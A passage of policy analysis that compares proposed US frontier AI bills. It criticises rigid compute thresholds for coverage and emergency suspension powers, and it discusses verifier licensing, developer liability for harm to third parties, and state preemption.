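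Under the bill, the regulator can raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The regulator must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. It must review the threshold at least every two years, and a change can't take effect for another 180 days. If the compute needed for a given ability still halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 13 over those 30 months. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that an earlier, even more rigid bill would have required a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition.

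The bill requires verifiers to explain how their methods will keep pace with technology, and the regulator must revoke a verifier's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports the bill, told Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". That is a good argument for flexible test methods, but the compute threshold still determines which models the verifiers look at.

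The threshold also limits the bill's emergency powers. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Willfully breaking an order would be a crime, but developers would have fair notice because each order must state its restrictions. However, the Secretary couldn't use this power on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, no matter how dangerous it was. A compute threshold is a sensible filter for routine paperwork, when nobody has tested the model yet, but it makes much less sense once officials have evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

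The sponsors of the other two bills describe what the bills cover in more general terms. Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The most advanced models aren't always the most dangerous, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained models suggest. Because the act would require approval before release, developers need to know in advance whether it covers a model. A clear rule about coverage is therefore more useful in this act than in a law that applies after harm occurs.

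*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as covering "frontier artificial intelligence" and quotes Jacobs as saying it is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Hashim and colleagues report that the act would let CAISI require limits on the growth of a model's capabilities "or on inputs" to its development. Officials could then switch between limiting an outcome and limiting a technique. If developers found a way around a limit on compute, CAISI could limit capabilities instead, provided it had a reliable way to measure them.

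The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A court could apply that rule after the harm occurred, without predicting which models were dangerous. Most of the act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. Without that restriction, a state could extend such requirements to models below the federal compute threshold while Congress or the regulator decided whether to change the threshold.
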